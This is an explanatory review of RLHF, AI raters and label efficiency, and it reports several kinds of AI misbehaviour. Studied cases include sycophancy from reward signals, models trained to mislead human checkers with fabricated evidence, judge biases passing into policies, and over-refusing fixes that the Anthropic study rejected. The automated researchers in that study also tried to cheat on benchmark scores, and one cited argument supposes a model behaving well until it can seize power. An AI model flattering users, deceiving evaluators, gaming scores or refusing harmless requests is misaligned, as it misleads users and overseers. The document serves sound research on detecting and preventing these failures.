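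Changes to the reward that are harmless individually can cause harm together. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.5 points higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.3 points higher. Adding either signal alone leaves the honest answer 0.2 points ahead, but adding both puts the flattering answer 0.1 points ahead, so the policy learns to flatter.

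The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results and launched it. The user trial was a weak check on the new reward because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a test that uses the same kind of ratings.

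OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to reduce the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned a trial phase for volunteers. It also said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch, even based on testers' impressions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also promised to change its training techniques and said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

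OpenAI's explanation is its own early assessment and includes no results from training the same model without the users' ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating from evaluators, but empty rhetoric, evasive wording, unverified claims and misleading half-truths became more common in one of the paper's benchmarks.

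### Wrong answers that persuade people

Unlike users giving a thumbs-up, the people tested in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) were trying to check facts. In one task, 35 experienced readers saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of the answers. They had three minutes to choose the right answer. In the other task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgments.

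The gold labels came from people without a time limit. Three to five readers had settled the answer to each question, and each programming problem had an average of 34 tests. Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, using three different rewards, and had people judge outputs for 250 questions in each task:

| Task and reward | Human judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
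|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it doesn't depend on how many questions each version got right. Readers did worse than chance with the model trained on the first reward. The share of outputs people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, although the share that were correct hardly rose. People weren't trying less hard, since readers used their full three minutes in both cases and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

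The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own models.

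A later attempt to repeat part of the experiment casts doubt on how typical the training was. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the stories in the reading task to about a tenth of their length before the policy received them. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story, so they could judge only how plausible an argument sounded.

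Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell while the reward rose. The missing text explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but other details of the original set-up must have contributed to the fall. The replication covers only the Chatbot Arena reward and didn't repeat the tests with people. In the programming task, the original code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

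Wen and colleagues answer the criticism in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the same critique. They say they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document, and that many developers shorten inputs.

The measurements on people still hold after this critique, because the readers had the whole passage and still accepted many more wrong answers after RLHF. But the critique suggests that the likely cause is RLHF with a reward assigned without a way to check the facts, rather than RLHF in general. This is still common, for instance when an AI rater compares two summaries without the source document, or when crowdworkers have too little time to check facts. Giving raters the evidence may therefore do more good than buying more labels from raters who don't have it.

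### How an AI rater's habits reach the policy

A policy can also pick up an AI rater's habits without a visible drop in average quality. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 otherwise, and "I don't know" always earned half a point.

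A judge's isolated mistakes did little harm. If a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the policy memorised that answer for that question, but the effect hardly carried over to new questions. Mistakes that followed a pattern did carry over. One strict judge tended to reject answers about the capitals of countries that no longer exist. The 750 training questions included twelve such capitals that a Llama model could already name, and the judge rejected eleven of its correct answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other such capitals it could name before, including Rome for the Roman Empire, but it still named nearly all the capitals of present-day countries.

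To confirm that those twelve verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance set them by hand and changed nothing else. With a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the true answer key would, Llama refused 5% of the new questions about former capitals when all twelve verdicts were favourable and 90% when all were unfavourable. Llama had retained the knowledge, since it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly when the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know".

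Training also widened the gap between categories that a judge treated differently. A judge based on the OLMo model rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former countries and 46% of those about present-day ones. The policy trained with that judge refused 89% for former countries and 5% for present-day ones. Averages did not reveal this problem, because policies trained with real judges refused about as many known answers overall as policies trained with equally strict random rejections (25.5 and 26.6 per 100 questions). A majority vote of five judges did not solve it either, because the judges shared the bias against answers about former countries. Policies trained on their vote lost 85% and 95% of the answers in that category.

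The experiment only used judges that scored single answers, but a reward model trained on preference pairs could well spread a shared error in the same way.

Yue and Vance also found that a policy easily picks up a grader's preferences about form. In all eight runs, a grader that favoured long answers made the policy write longer answers to new questions. This makes self-preference a concern for training as well as evaluation. The experiments described earlier measured only the judges' verdicts, not how much of the bias reaches a policy. If the bias is mainly about style, a policy could pick it up as easily as it did the preference for length.

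Some traits can pass between models through data unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues introduced a method for testing this. Researchers make a model favour some animal and have it write lists of numbers, then train a second copy on the lists and check whether it now favours the same animal. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) applies the method to models that haven't been trained as assistants. In both studies, the second model learns from what the first one wrote, so neither tests preference labels.

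*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) did test them. A neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote the lists of numbers, and another copy, instructed to love cats, lions or pandas, acted as the AI rater. In each pair, the preferred list was the one whose probability the instruction raised more. The team then used DPO to train one policy on these pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. The first policy was more inclined than the second to name the rater's animal on 82% of questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas, which is about chance level.

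This way of labelling isolates the bias by subtracting the probability that the model assigns to each list without the instruction. Developers normally ask the rater which response it prefers. When Magistrali and colleagues did that, the corresponding figures fell to 0%, 12% and 34%, so the labels, if anything, moved the policies the wrong way. With a rater trained to have the preference, the figures ranged from 0% to 84%, depending on the animal and the instruction. Ordinary AI labels may carry hidden traits, but the experiment doesn't show that they do so reliably.

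*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) studied scores given during training instead of labels. The policy, a model of 1 to 2 billion parameters, wrote invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model that had been made to prefer one animal, and the reward was the probability it assigned to the text. The policy picked up the preference in 17 of 46 valid set-ups, but the effect was small. On average, the relative probability of two animals' names changed by about 7%, and the policy's answers seldom changed. In similar tests, a judge's preference for rude or harsh answers sometimes affected the policy's answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer of animal preferences from judges in a different model family, or from larger judges in the same family. These results give developers a reason not to use a copy of the policy as its judge, though failing to detect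 transfer from other judges doesn't prove there is none.

### Checking a finished model

Many of these failures escaped notice because the check shared a weakness with the reward. A developer can reduce that risk with the following procedure:

1. Before training, collect gold labels for a set of prompts. Don't use them to train the reward model, adjust the AI rater's instructions or choose a threshold.
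2. Save copies of the policy at regular intervals during training. Have each copy answer the same prompts, and compare the reward with the gold quality at each point.
3. Give experts a sample of answers from the starting model and the finished one, with more time and better sources than the original raters had.
4. Score a larger set of answers with an evaluation judge from a model family that supplied neither the AI rater nor the training responses.
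5. Break down all the results by subject and by group of users, and compare them with the starting model's.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Unused gold labels | A policy that satisfies the reward model but not careful raters | Mistakes that the careful raters make too |
| Reward compared with gold quality | When over-optimization began | Mistakes in the gold labels, and failures on other kinds of prompt |
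| Experts with more time | Wrong answers that convince hurried raters | Failures too rare for a small sample, and a right answer where experts disagree |
| Judge from another family | Responses that exploit one rater's quirks, and self-preference | Mistakes that most language models share |
| Results by subject and group | Losses that an average hides | Losses in categories that nobody thought to separate |

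Keeping the gold labels separate matters even when a developer only adjusts a rater's instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software projects used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. About 400 comparisons not used for tuning are enough to measure a win rate to within 5 percentage points.

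The gold labels in step 2 have to cover the responses the policy writes during training, not only a fixed test set, as *EvoRS* (2026) points out. For tasks with right and wrong answers, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses a convenient measure, the share of outputs that are wrong but accepted by the judge. To avoid counting the judge's initial mistakes as exploitation, it counts only the rise since the start of training, and only if that rise reaches 5 percentage points in two successive checks.

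Accuracy on the training problems can be misleading. It rose during training in 11 of Wang's 12 combinations of policy and judge. But where Wang looked more closely, most of the rise came from the policy choosing its most likely answer more consistently, and that answer was not correct more often. Testing the policy on the same unseen problems throughout training and recording its most likely answer to each avoids this problem.

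Experts are expensive, so the developer should use them where hurried raters are most likely to make mistakes. The most useful figure is the share of wrong answers that the original raters accept, measured before and after training. Wen and colleagues found an increase of 24 percentage points, and about 100 wrong answers from each version of the model would be enough to clearly distinguish an increase that large from chance.

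A larger judge may still not be independent of the judge used in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trained policies with either a small Qwen model or GPT-OSS-20B as judge, and evaluated them with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B is from a different family than the Qwen model, but the same family as GPT-OSS-20B. Even judges from different families share many errors. In the experiment with capitals, when one of four judges from different companies rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

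To break down results by subject, the developer needs enough questions on each one. Twenty are plenty to reveal a loss like the one on former capitals. But if a policy refuses one question in ten on some subject, a set of 20 will contain no refusals 12% of the time. The developer can choose subjects by finding those where the AI rater rejects an unusually high share of the answers that the gold labels mark as correct. To break down results by user group, the developer needs gold labels from members of each group.

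All five checks can miss a trait that is unrelated to the test prompts. Kim and Choi could detect an animal preference only by training two copies of the policy with different judges and comparing them, because the changes common to both runs were larger than the trait. A developer who suspects a particular rater can do the same, but this requires a second training run, and the developer still has to guess which questions to ask the two models.

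## Whether cheaper labels advance alignment research

Checking a finished model properly takes gold labels, expert time and sometimes a second training run. A developer who saves money on ordinary labels could spend it on those checks, or could simply train the same model for less. People who say that label efficiency helps AI safety research may mean any of four things:

1. Cheaper labels lower the cost of training that developers would do anyway.
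2. They free expert raters for the hard cases.
3. They let small research groups run experiments that used to need a company's labelling budget.
4. They help people supervise AI systems whose work they can't judge unaided.

### What each claim requires

The savings from using AI labels in training are well documented. In the studies that compared prices, a human label cost $0.67 to $1.30 and an AI label cost $0.001 to $0.06. But a developer can use those savings to make a chatbot more pleasant or persuasive, so they aren't a safety benefit in themselves.

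Needing fewer labels frees experts for hard cases only if the developer spends the saved time on those cases. Suppose a developer has been buying 200,000 labels that take 90 seconds each, or 5,000 hours of work. If 20,000 labels can train the policy just as well, the same hours allow 15 minutes per label. With 2,000 labels, they allow two and a half hours each.

Experts also cost more per hour. Anthropic paid human safety researchers $150 an hour in a study of automated research. At that rate, 1,000 labels that each took an hour of thought would cost $150,000, slightly more than the cost of 200,000 ordinary labels at Lee and colleagues' price. Replacing the ordinary labels with expert ones on that budget would require a 200-fold reduction in the number of labels. Asghari and colleagues measured a tenfold reduction, using a simulated rater that doesn't become more accurate with more time.

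The claim about small research groups has the most direct support. AlpacaFarm, a simulator that Stanford researchers released in 2023, replaces crowdworkers with prompts to commercial language models at about a fiftieth of the price. To test it, the team trained eleven models on 10,000 pairs with human labels. The training methods ranked in nearly the same order as with simulated labels, which suggests that a group without money for raters can still learn which method works better.

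When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied all the labels, training in the simulator didn't reproduce the over-optimization that the team saw with human labels. To reproduce it, they had to combine several simulated annotators and flip a quarter of the labels at random. Random flips mimic careless raters, but not raters who consistently trust confident wrong answers. AlpacaEval, an evaluation tool that grew out of the project, favoured long responses so strongly that its developers added a length correction in 2024.

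Much of the later research on label efficiency also relies on simulated raters, including the experiments by Asghari, Melikidze, Ding and their colleagues. Cheap labels have therefore allowed research that might not otherwise have happened, but much of it studies how to learn efficiently from a language model's preferences rather than people's.

The claim about supervision is the hardest to support. Google DeepMind calls this problem "amplified oversight" rather than the more common "scalable oversight", which Jain and colleagues point out can also mean overseeing a large number of outputs. Cheap labels help with large numbers of outputs, but not with a proof that nobody on the labelling team can follow, unless the developer uses the savings to hire someone who can or to build tools that make the proof easier to check.

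### The dispute over RLHF's effects

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 experiments with Atari games and simulated robots, published a defence of his RLHF work in 2023. That work was partly meant to reduce the number of labels needed for training. He recalls that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took little interest in the deeper problems with it. He considered using simulated feedback to show that a practical amount of feedback was enough, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing.

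Christiano argues that researchers need to build the basic method before they can work productively on harder problems. More ambitious proposals use many of the same components. In debate, for instance, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and developers still have to train a model on the judge's expensive verdicts. Christiano also points out that much of the earlier alignment research would matter only if RLHF needed an unaffordable number of labels.

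The objection he discusses at greatest length is that RLHF makes AI systems more useful and profitable, and so brings dangerous capabilities closer. He replies that imitation learning worked nearly as well at the time, and that others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He adds that avoiding it would leave people underestimating what AI systems can do, which could lead to faster and more abrupt progress later. He roughly guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

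Another objection is that RLHF hides problems by training away their visible symptoms. Christiano accepts that a model can learn to do bad things that look fine. But he says researchers can still train models without RLHF, or use weak raters and have stronger ones check the results, which produces realistic examples of models misleading their supervisors. Others object that RLHF is less safe than imitation. Christiano thinks this is probably false for equally useful models, though he is uncertain and wants experiments. He concedes that if the whole approach of learning from human evaluations can't work, most of the benefits he describes aren't real.

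Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT had just shown how much RLHF mattered commercially. He attributed most of its success to RLHF and estimated that it had added about $10 billion to investment in AI capabilities, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. In his view, people were reacting to a free, convenient chat interface and to earlier progress in language models that they had not noticed.

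Their estimates were closer than their argument suggested. Habryka had in mind total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, of which $10 billion is 2–5%. Christiano readily accepted an increase of that size, and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka put the effect at eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly into building general AI. Neither could test these figures, since nobody can observe what would have happened without ChatGPT.

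Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023. He believed it was trained without RLHF and argued that it was too unreliable to sell. One commenter replied that Microsoft had trained it poorly and that supervised training on highly rated data could have worked much better. The example therefore doesn't show how much RLHF itself helps.

Events have partly supported the argument that RLHF is a step towards better oversight. CriticGPT, which points out errors to human reviewers, was trained with RLHF. But debate didn't make raters more accurate in DeepMind's fact-checking study. Christiano says he expected debate to start working with much smaller models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He considers this the best argument that the early RLHF work made little difference, since researchers could have waited for others to develop it.

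The concern about investment now applies less to cheaper AI labels. At Raghavendra and colleagues' price, a million AI labels cost about $1,100, so halving the price would hardly speed up AI development or advance safety. Methods that get more from expert human labels could still do both, because expert time remains expensive.

### Fewer labels from better judges

Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doesn't think that greater sample efficiency would amount to an alignment plan (*Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, December 2022). Raters may not know whether an action is good, or may be confidently wrong, in which case training rewards deception. Even with perfect feedback, a model could behave well until it had an opportunity to seize power.

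But he thinks efficiency could matter once researchers have answers to those problems. Developers would be in a much better position if aligning a model took only thousands of labels and critiques from an excellent team, rather than millions. He also worries that more efficient RLHF could bring powerful AI sooner. He concludes that the research probably helps alignment, but prefers that researchers do it privately and doesn't normally recommend funding it.

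Jan Brauner, posting as JanB, questioned why Shlegeris was more enthusiastic about methods that build on RLHF, such as debate. If fewer labels were needed, experts could deliberate at length over each one. Brauner expected this to work at least as well as several rounds of debate judged by hurried lay people, and he pointed out that the more elaborate methods also increase capabilities.

The closest test of Brauner's idea is Liu and colleagues' work at Skywork, where annotators improved the reward model far more with the full protocol than unaided. This supports spending more on each judgment, but the extra help came partly from AI tools, and the team measured scores on reward model benchmarks, not the safety of a trained policy.

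David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, was more worried about what training does with the judgments. He distinguished a reward model's score from the quick human choices it predicts, and both from the verdict a research group would reach with unlimited time and assistance. He was concerned about the gap between quick choices and careful verdicts, while Gao and colleagues studied the gap between a reward model and its labels. Greater sample efficiency narrows the gap that concerned Dalrymple only if the developer uses it to buy more careful verdicts.

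He also argued that reinforcement learning exploits rater error more than filtering does. Filtering means generating many responses and keeping those that raters like. In human writing, answers that sound well reasoned are more often true. He argued that filtering preserves some of that correlation, while reinforcement learning can break it by strengthening whatever makes an answer sound good.

Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, illustrated this with a toy model that divides its effort between several abilities. Suppose one ability produces answers that average 1.0 for both persuasiveness and truth, and another produces answers that average 1.2 for persuasiveness and 0 for truth. If training rewards only persuasiveness, the model puts all its effort into the second ability, and average truth falls to 0. Filtering the original model's answers for persuasiveness still tends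 to select true ones, because the first ability produces some of the persuasive answers.

Christiano replied that the toy model is built so that it can't improve both qualities at once. Marks himself doubted that the model explained over-optimization in practice, because over-optimization also occurs with best-of-n sampling, which is a form of filtering. Shlegeris pointed to Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling showed similar relationships between the reward model's score and the gold score. The case for filtering therefore remains unsettled, but a mistake that raters share can distort the results of either method.

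### Problems that more feedback doesn't solve

Stephen Casper and colleagues surveyed more than 250 papers on RLHF in 2023. They separated problems that better versions of RLHF might solve from more fundamental ones that need other methods as well. Their examples of fundamental problems are that people can't reliably judge difficult work, that a model can mislead them, and that a single reward function can't represent people who disagree. They also warned of "capabilities capture", in which RLHF improves AI systems' capabilities more visibly than their safety.

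Later experiments have mostly supported their concerns about human judgment. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, even when they could see the evidence. The findings on reward models are more mixed. Casper and colleagues say these models can generalise badly even from correct labels, but in Gao and colleagues' tests more labels reduced over-optimisation, so quantity helps when the labels are right.

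A simple calculation shows why it helps less when they aren't. Suppose five people each judge a sentence correctly 75% of the time, and one person's mistakes reveal nothing about another's. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

P(majority right) = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

With p at 0.75, this is 0.237 + 0.396 + 0.264, or about 90%. In DeepMind's fact-checking study, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and each sentence had about 5.5 ratings, yet the majority was right only 80.6% of the time. Other assumptions about the raters come much closer to that figure:

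| Assumption | Average rater | Majority of five | Majority of a vast number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, and 75% accurate on every sentence | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| Independent, but 90% accurate on three fifths of sentences and 52.5% on the rest | 75% | 81% | 100% |
| Independent, but 95% accurate on three fifths of sentences and 45% on the rest | 75% | 76% | 60% |
| All give the same verdict on 62% of sentences, and are independent on the rest | 75% | 81% | about 85% |

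Uneven difficulty alone could therefore explain the DeepMind result. On sentences where each rater is right 52.5% of the time, adding raters makes the majority more accurate, but reaching 90% accuracy would take about 650 raters. If each rater is right only 45% of the time, adding more makes the majority more likely to be wrong. This form of shared error can happen without any contact between raters, for instance if they all find the same misleading web page.

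The scoring rules may explain a little more. Jain and colleagues marked tied votes as "Inaccurate", which is wrong whenever the sentence was accurate. Suppose half the sentences had five ratings and half had six, from independent raters who were each right 75% of the time. Even if the rule got every tie wrong, it would lower majority accuracy by only 3.3 points. The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the same majority vote, so details of the calculation may account for about four points, but 84.7% is also below 90%.

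The team also counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, so raters who gave a definite verdict must have been right more than 75.1% of the time. If the vote left out the unsure answers and raters' errors were independent, the expected majority accuracy would be above 90%. This scoring rule therefore makes the shortfall harder to explain.

A developer can investigate the cause by looking at votes on sentences with gold labels. If the votes on difficult sentences are nearly even, more raters or more time may help. If most raters confidently choose the same wrong answer, buying more labels from the same crowd would only make the mistake look better supported, so the developer needs better evidence, clearer instructions or raters with different knowledge.

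### Safety measures that follow capability

Even a real improvement in a model's behaviour may have little to do with safety research, because many measures of safety improve as models become more capable. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues called presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing" and proposed a way to detect it. They tested many models on ordinary capability benchmarks and combined each model's results into a single score, using the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models. They calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on this capability score.

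Scores on several popular benchmarks correlated closely with models' general capabilities, including tests of truthfulness and of how well people like a model's responses. Scores on others, such as tests of social bias, did not. A benchmark with a close correlation can still be worthwhile, since a truthful answer is useful whatever made the model more truthful. But the correlation suggests that scores would rise with ordinary progress, so researchers need other evidence that their method made a difference.

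This matters for label efficiency because researchers usually report win rates. Asghari and colleagues call efficient exploration a "cornerstone" on the path to safe superintelligence. They reason that more informative data speeds up learning of both new capabilities and the human preferences that should guide their use. But they measured only win rates with a simulated rater, and did not test whether the policy deceived people, refused dangerous requests or admitted uncertainty.

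Their example of an improved response answers a math problem about how far someone walked. The model trained with offline RLHF made an algebra mistake and concluded that none of the four options was correct, while the model trained with efficient exploration found the right answer, 50 km. This improvement is useful, but it is in capability rather than alignment.

Efficient exploration could still contribute to oversight. Asghari and colleagues suggest, as future work, that a person could check an AI's explanation of why one response is better, which might make difficult comparisons easier to judge. If each check took an expert an hour, the choice of which checks to request would matter a great deal. Asghari and colleagues haven't tested this idea, so the "cornerstone" claim is still a research goal.

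### Anthropic's automated researchers

An Anthropic study published in August 2026 did measure safety outcomes. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on a single GPU, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results and could build on one another's code, for up to 48 hours. For each benchmark, the team calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method had achieved:

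share of gap closed = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

If a model starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.9, it has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The team combined the benchmarks using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give 57%.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods usually helped on Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI invents conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

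The agents' best methods beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers worked on. But each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the two results as directly comparable.

### What role labels played in that study

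The agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) needed hardly any new preference labels. The rules barred them from using a larger model to generate training data and from writing the answers themselves. According to the later version of the paper, 94% of the 1,601 proposed methods used data built from templates or programs, 88% used public datasets, and 74% used responses from the model in training. Most methods combined these sources.

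With one method for reducing sycophancy, an agent could make a preference pair without a rater. The model answers a question, and a template adds a challenge such as "Are you sure?". The same model then writes two replies, one under an instruction to keep to its answer and the other under an instruction to give in. The agent can label the preferred reply from the instructions alone, and it trains the model on the pair with DPO.

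A shortage of labels doesn't seem to have held the agents back. For seven of the ten failures, a method's score had almost no correlation with the size of its training set. The typical size ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. The better methods also differed in other ways, so adding data to a given method might still have helped.

Human judgment entered mainly through the measurements. Researchers chose which failures to study and, before accepting a benchmark, inspected about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. Earlier researchers had written the benchmarks and their gold labels, and some of the public training data contained human preferences. This suggests that for well-understood failures, a developer may gain more from a reliable test than from more training labels.

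The original version said that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. The later version says only that the benchmarks and evaluations are fixed in advance. This is more accurate because people wrote the gold labels and AI judges score some of the responses, so the labels or the scores could contain shared errors. The new title also limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

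In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why that limit matters. Much alignment research involves vague tasks whose results people can't easily check, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that the next model was safe. This could happen even if no AI system was trying to sabotage the research.

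Some automated research already studies supervision more directly. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, agents studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) connects that work to scalable oversight, because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) is closer to Chen and colleagues' approach, and uses an agent to reduce safety failures such as sycophancy and political bias with minimal human involvement.

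### What the safety gains cost

Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly lowered the model's score in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so this rule could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. Anthropic's summary says the fixes didn't degrade capabilities, but the paper says only that they "largely" preserved them.

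These results don't look like safetywashing, since safety improved while at least one capability probably declined. But a model can also appear safer by refusing more often. In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten safety measures at once. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6. The team rejected another method that scored 48.0 because it made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Of the 73 methods they rejected in that run, 69 increased such refusals.

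The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of the 1,601 attempts the team monitored. In most of these cases, they resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods the team reported came from an attempt flagged for cheating, but more determined agents might hide what they were doing.

The study also included an early experiment with a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had already had some alignment training. With about 2,400 examples, the best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released version. Anthropic calls this about 15,000 times as efficient as its normal procedure, which would imply that the normal procedure uses roughly 36 million examples.

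That comparison exaggerates what 2,400 examples can replace. Sonnet 5 searched for data that would improve the Petri score and tried more than 50 solutions, while Anthropic's full procedure has to prepare the model for far more than ten kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues also compare their total with the roughly 300,000 preference pairs used for Tülu 3 and the 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, about 125 and 580 times as many. Those datasets were also used to teach general helpfulness. The experiment supports using a small, targeted dataset to correct known failures late in training, but it doesn't show that developers can do without broader training.

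### When a label saving counts as safety progress

A label saving is better evidence of safety progress if the experiment meets four criteria.

To show that cheaper labels advance alignment research, researchers should name a harmful behaviour before training and test the finished policy for it. A higher win rate isn't enough, and neither is more accurate labelling, since Lee and colleagues found that large differences in label accuracy can have little effect on the policy.

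Better results on the comparisons that people find difficult would be one sign that cheaper labels advance alignment research. An average can hide both success and failure on these comparisons, so researchers should report them separately and have experts judge them with more time than the original raters had. If cheaper labels only save money on easy comparisons, they don't improve oversight.

Researchers can test whether the gains survive systematic rater error by adding a known mistake to the labels, such as a preference for confident wrong answers on one subject. They should then compare the new method with ordinary training on equally flawed labels. Random errors are too easy a test because they tend to cancel out.

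**Safety improves more than capability alone would predict.** Suppose that, across existing models, a 10-point rise in capability usually comes with a 6-point rise in a safety score. If a method raises capability by 5 points and safety by 8, capability would account for about 3 of the 8 points. Researchers also need to check that the other 5 don't come from the model refusing harmless requests.

Applied to three of the studies, the criteria give these results:

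| Criterion | Asghari and colleagues | Jain and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety outcome | No, only a simulated win rate | Accuracy of fact-checking labels, without training a policy | Yes, on benchmarks and audits |
| Hard cases | Not reported separately | Better than the AI alone on sentences it was unsure of | Only failures that benchmarks or audits can measure |
| Systematic rater error | Not tested | Confident AI mistakes remain | Not tested for errors in the benchmarks or AI judges |
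| Safety compared with capability | Not tested | Doesn't apply, since the team trained no policy | Safety rose, and instruction-following fell |

A research group could test all four criteria in one moderately sized experiment. With $10,000 for human work, it could buy about 14,900 quick labels at Lee and colleagues' price, or 500 expert labels at $20 each, enough for eight minutes of work per label at $150 an hour. The group would add the same AI labels to both sets, with a known mistake planted in them, and train one policy on each set. Experts who hadn't supplied any labels would then count the persuasive wrong answers each policy gave, both on the subject with the planted mistake and elsewhere. The group would also test whether any improvement came with reduced capability or more needless refusals.
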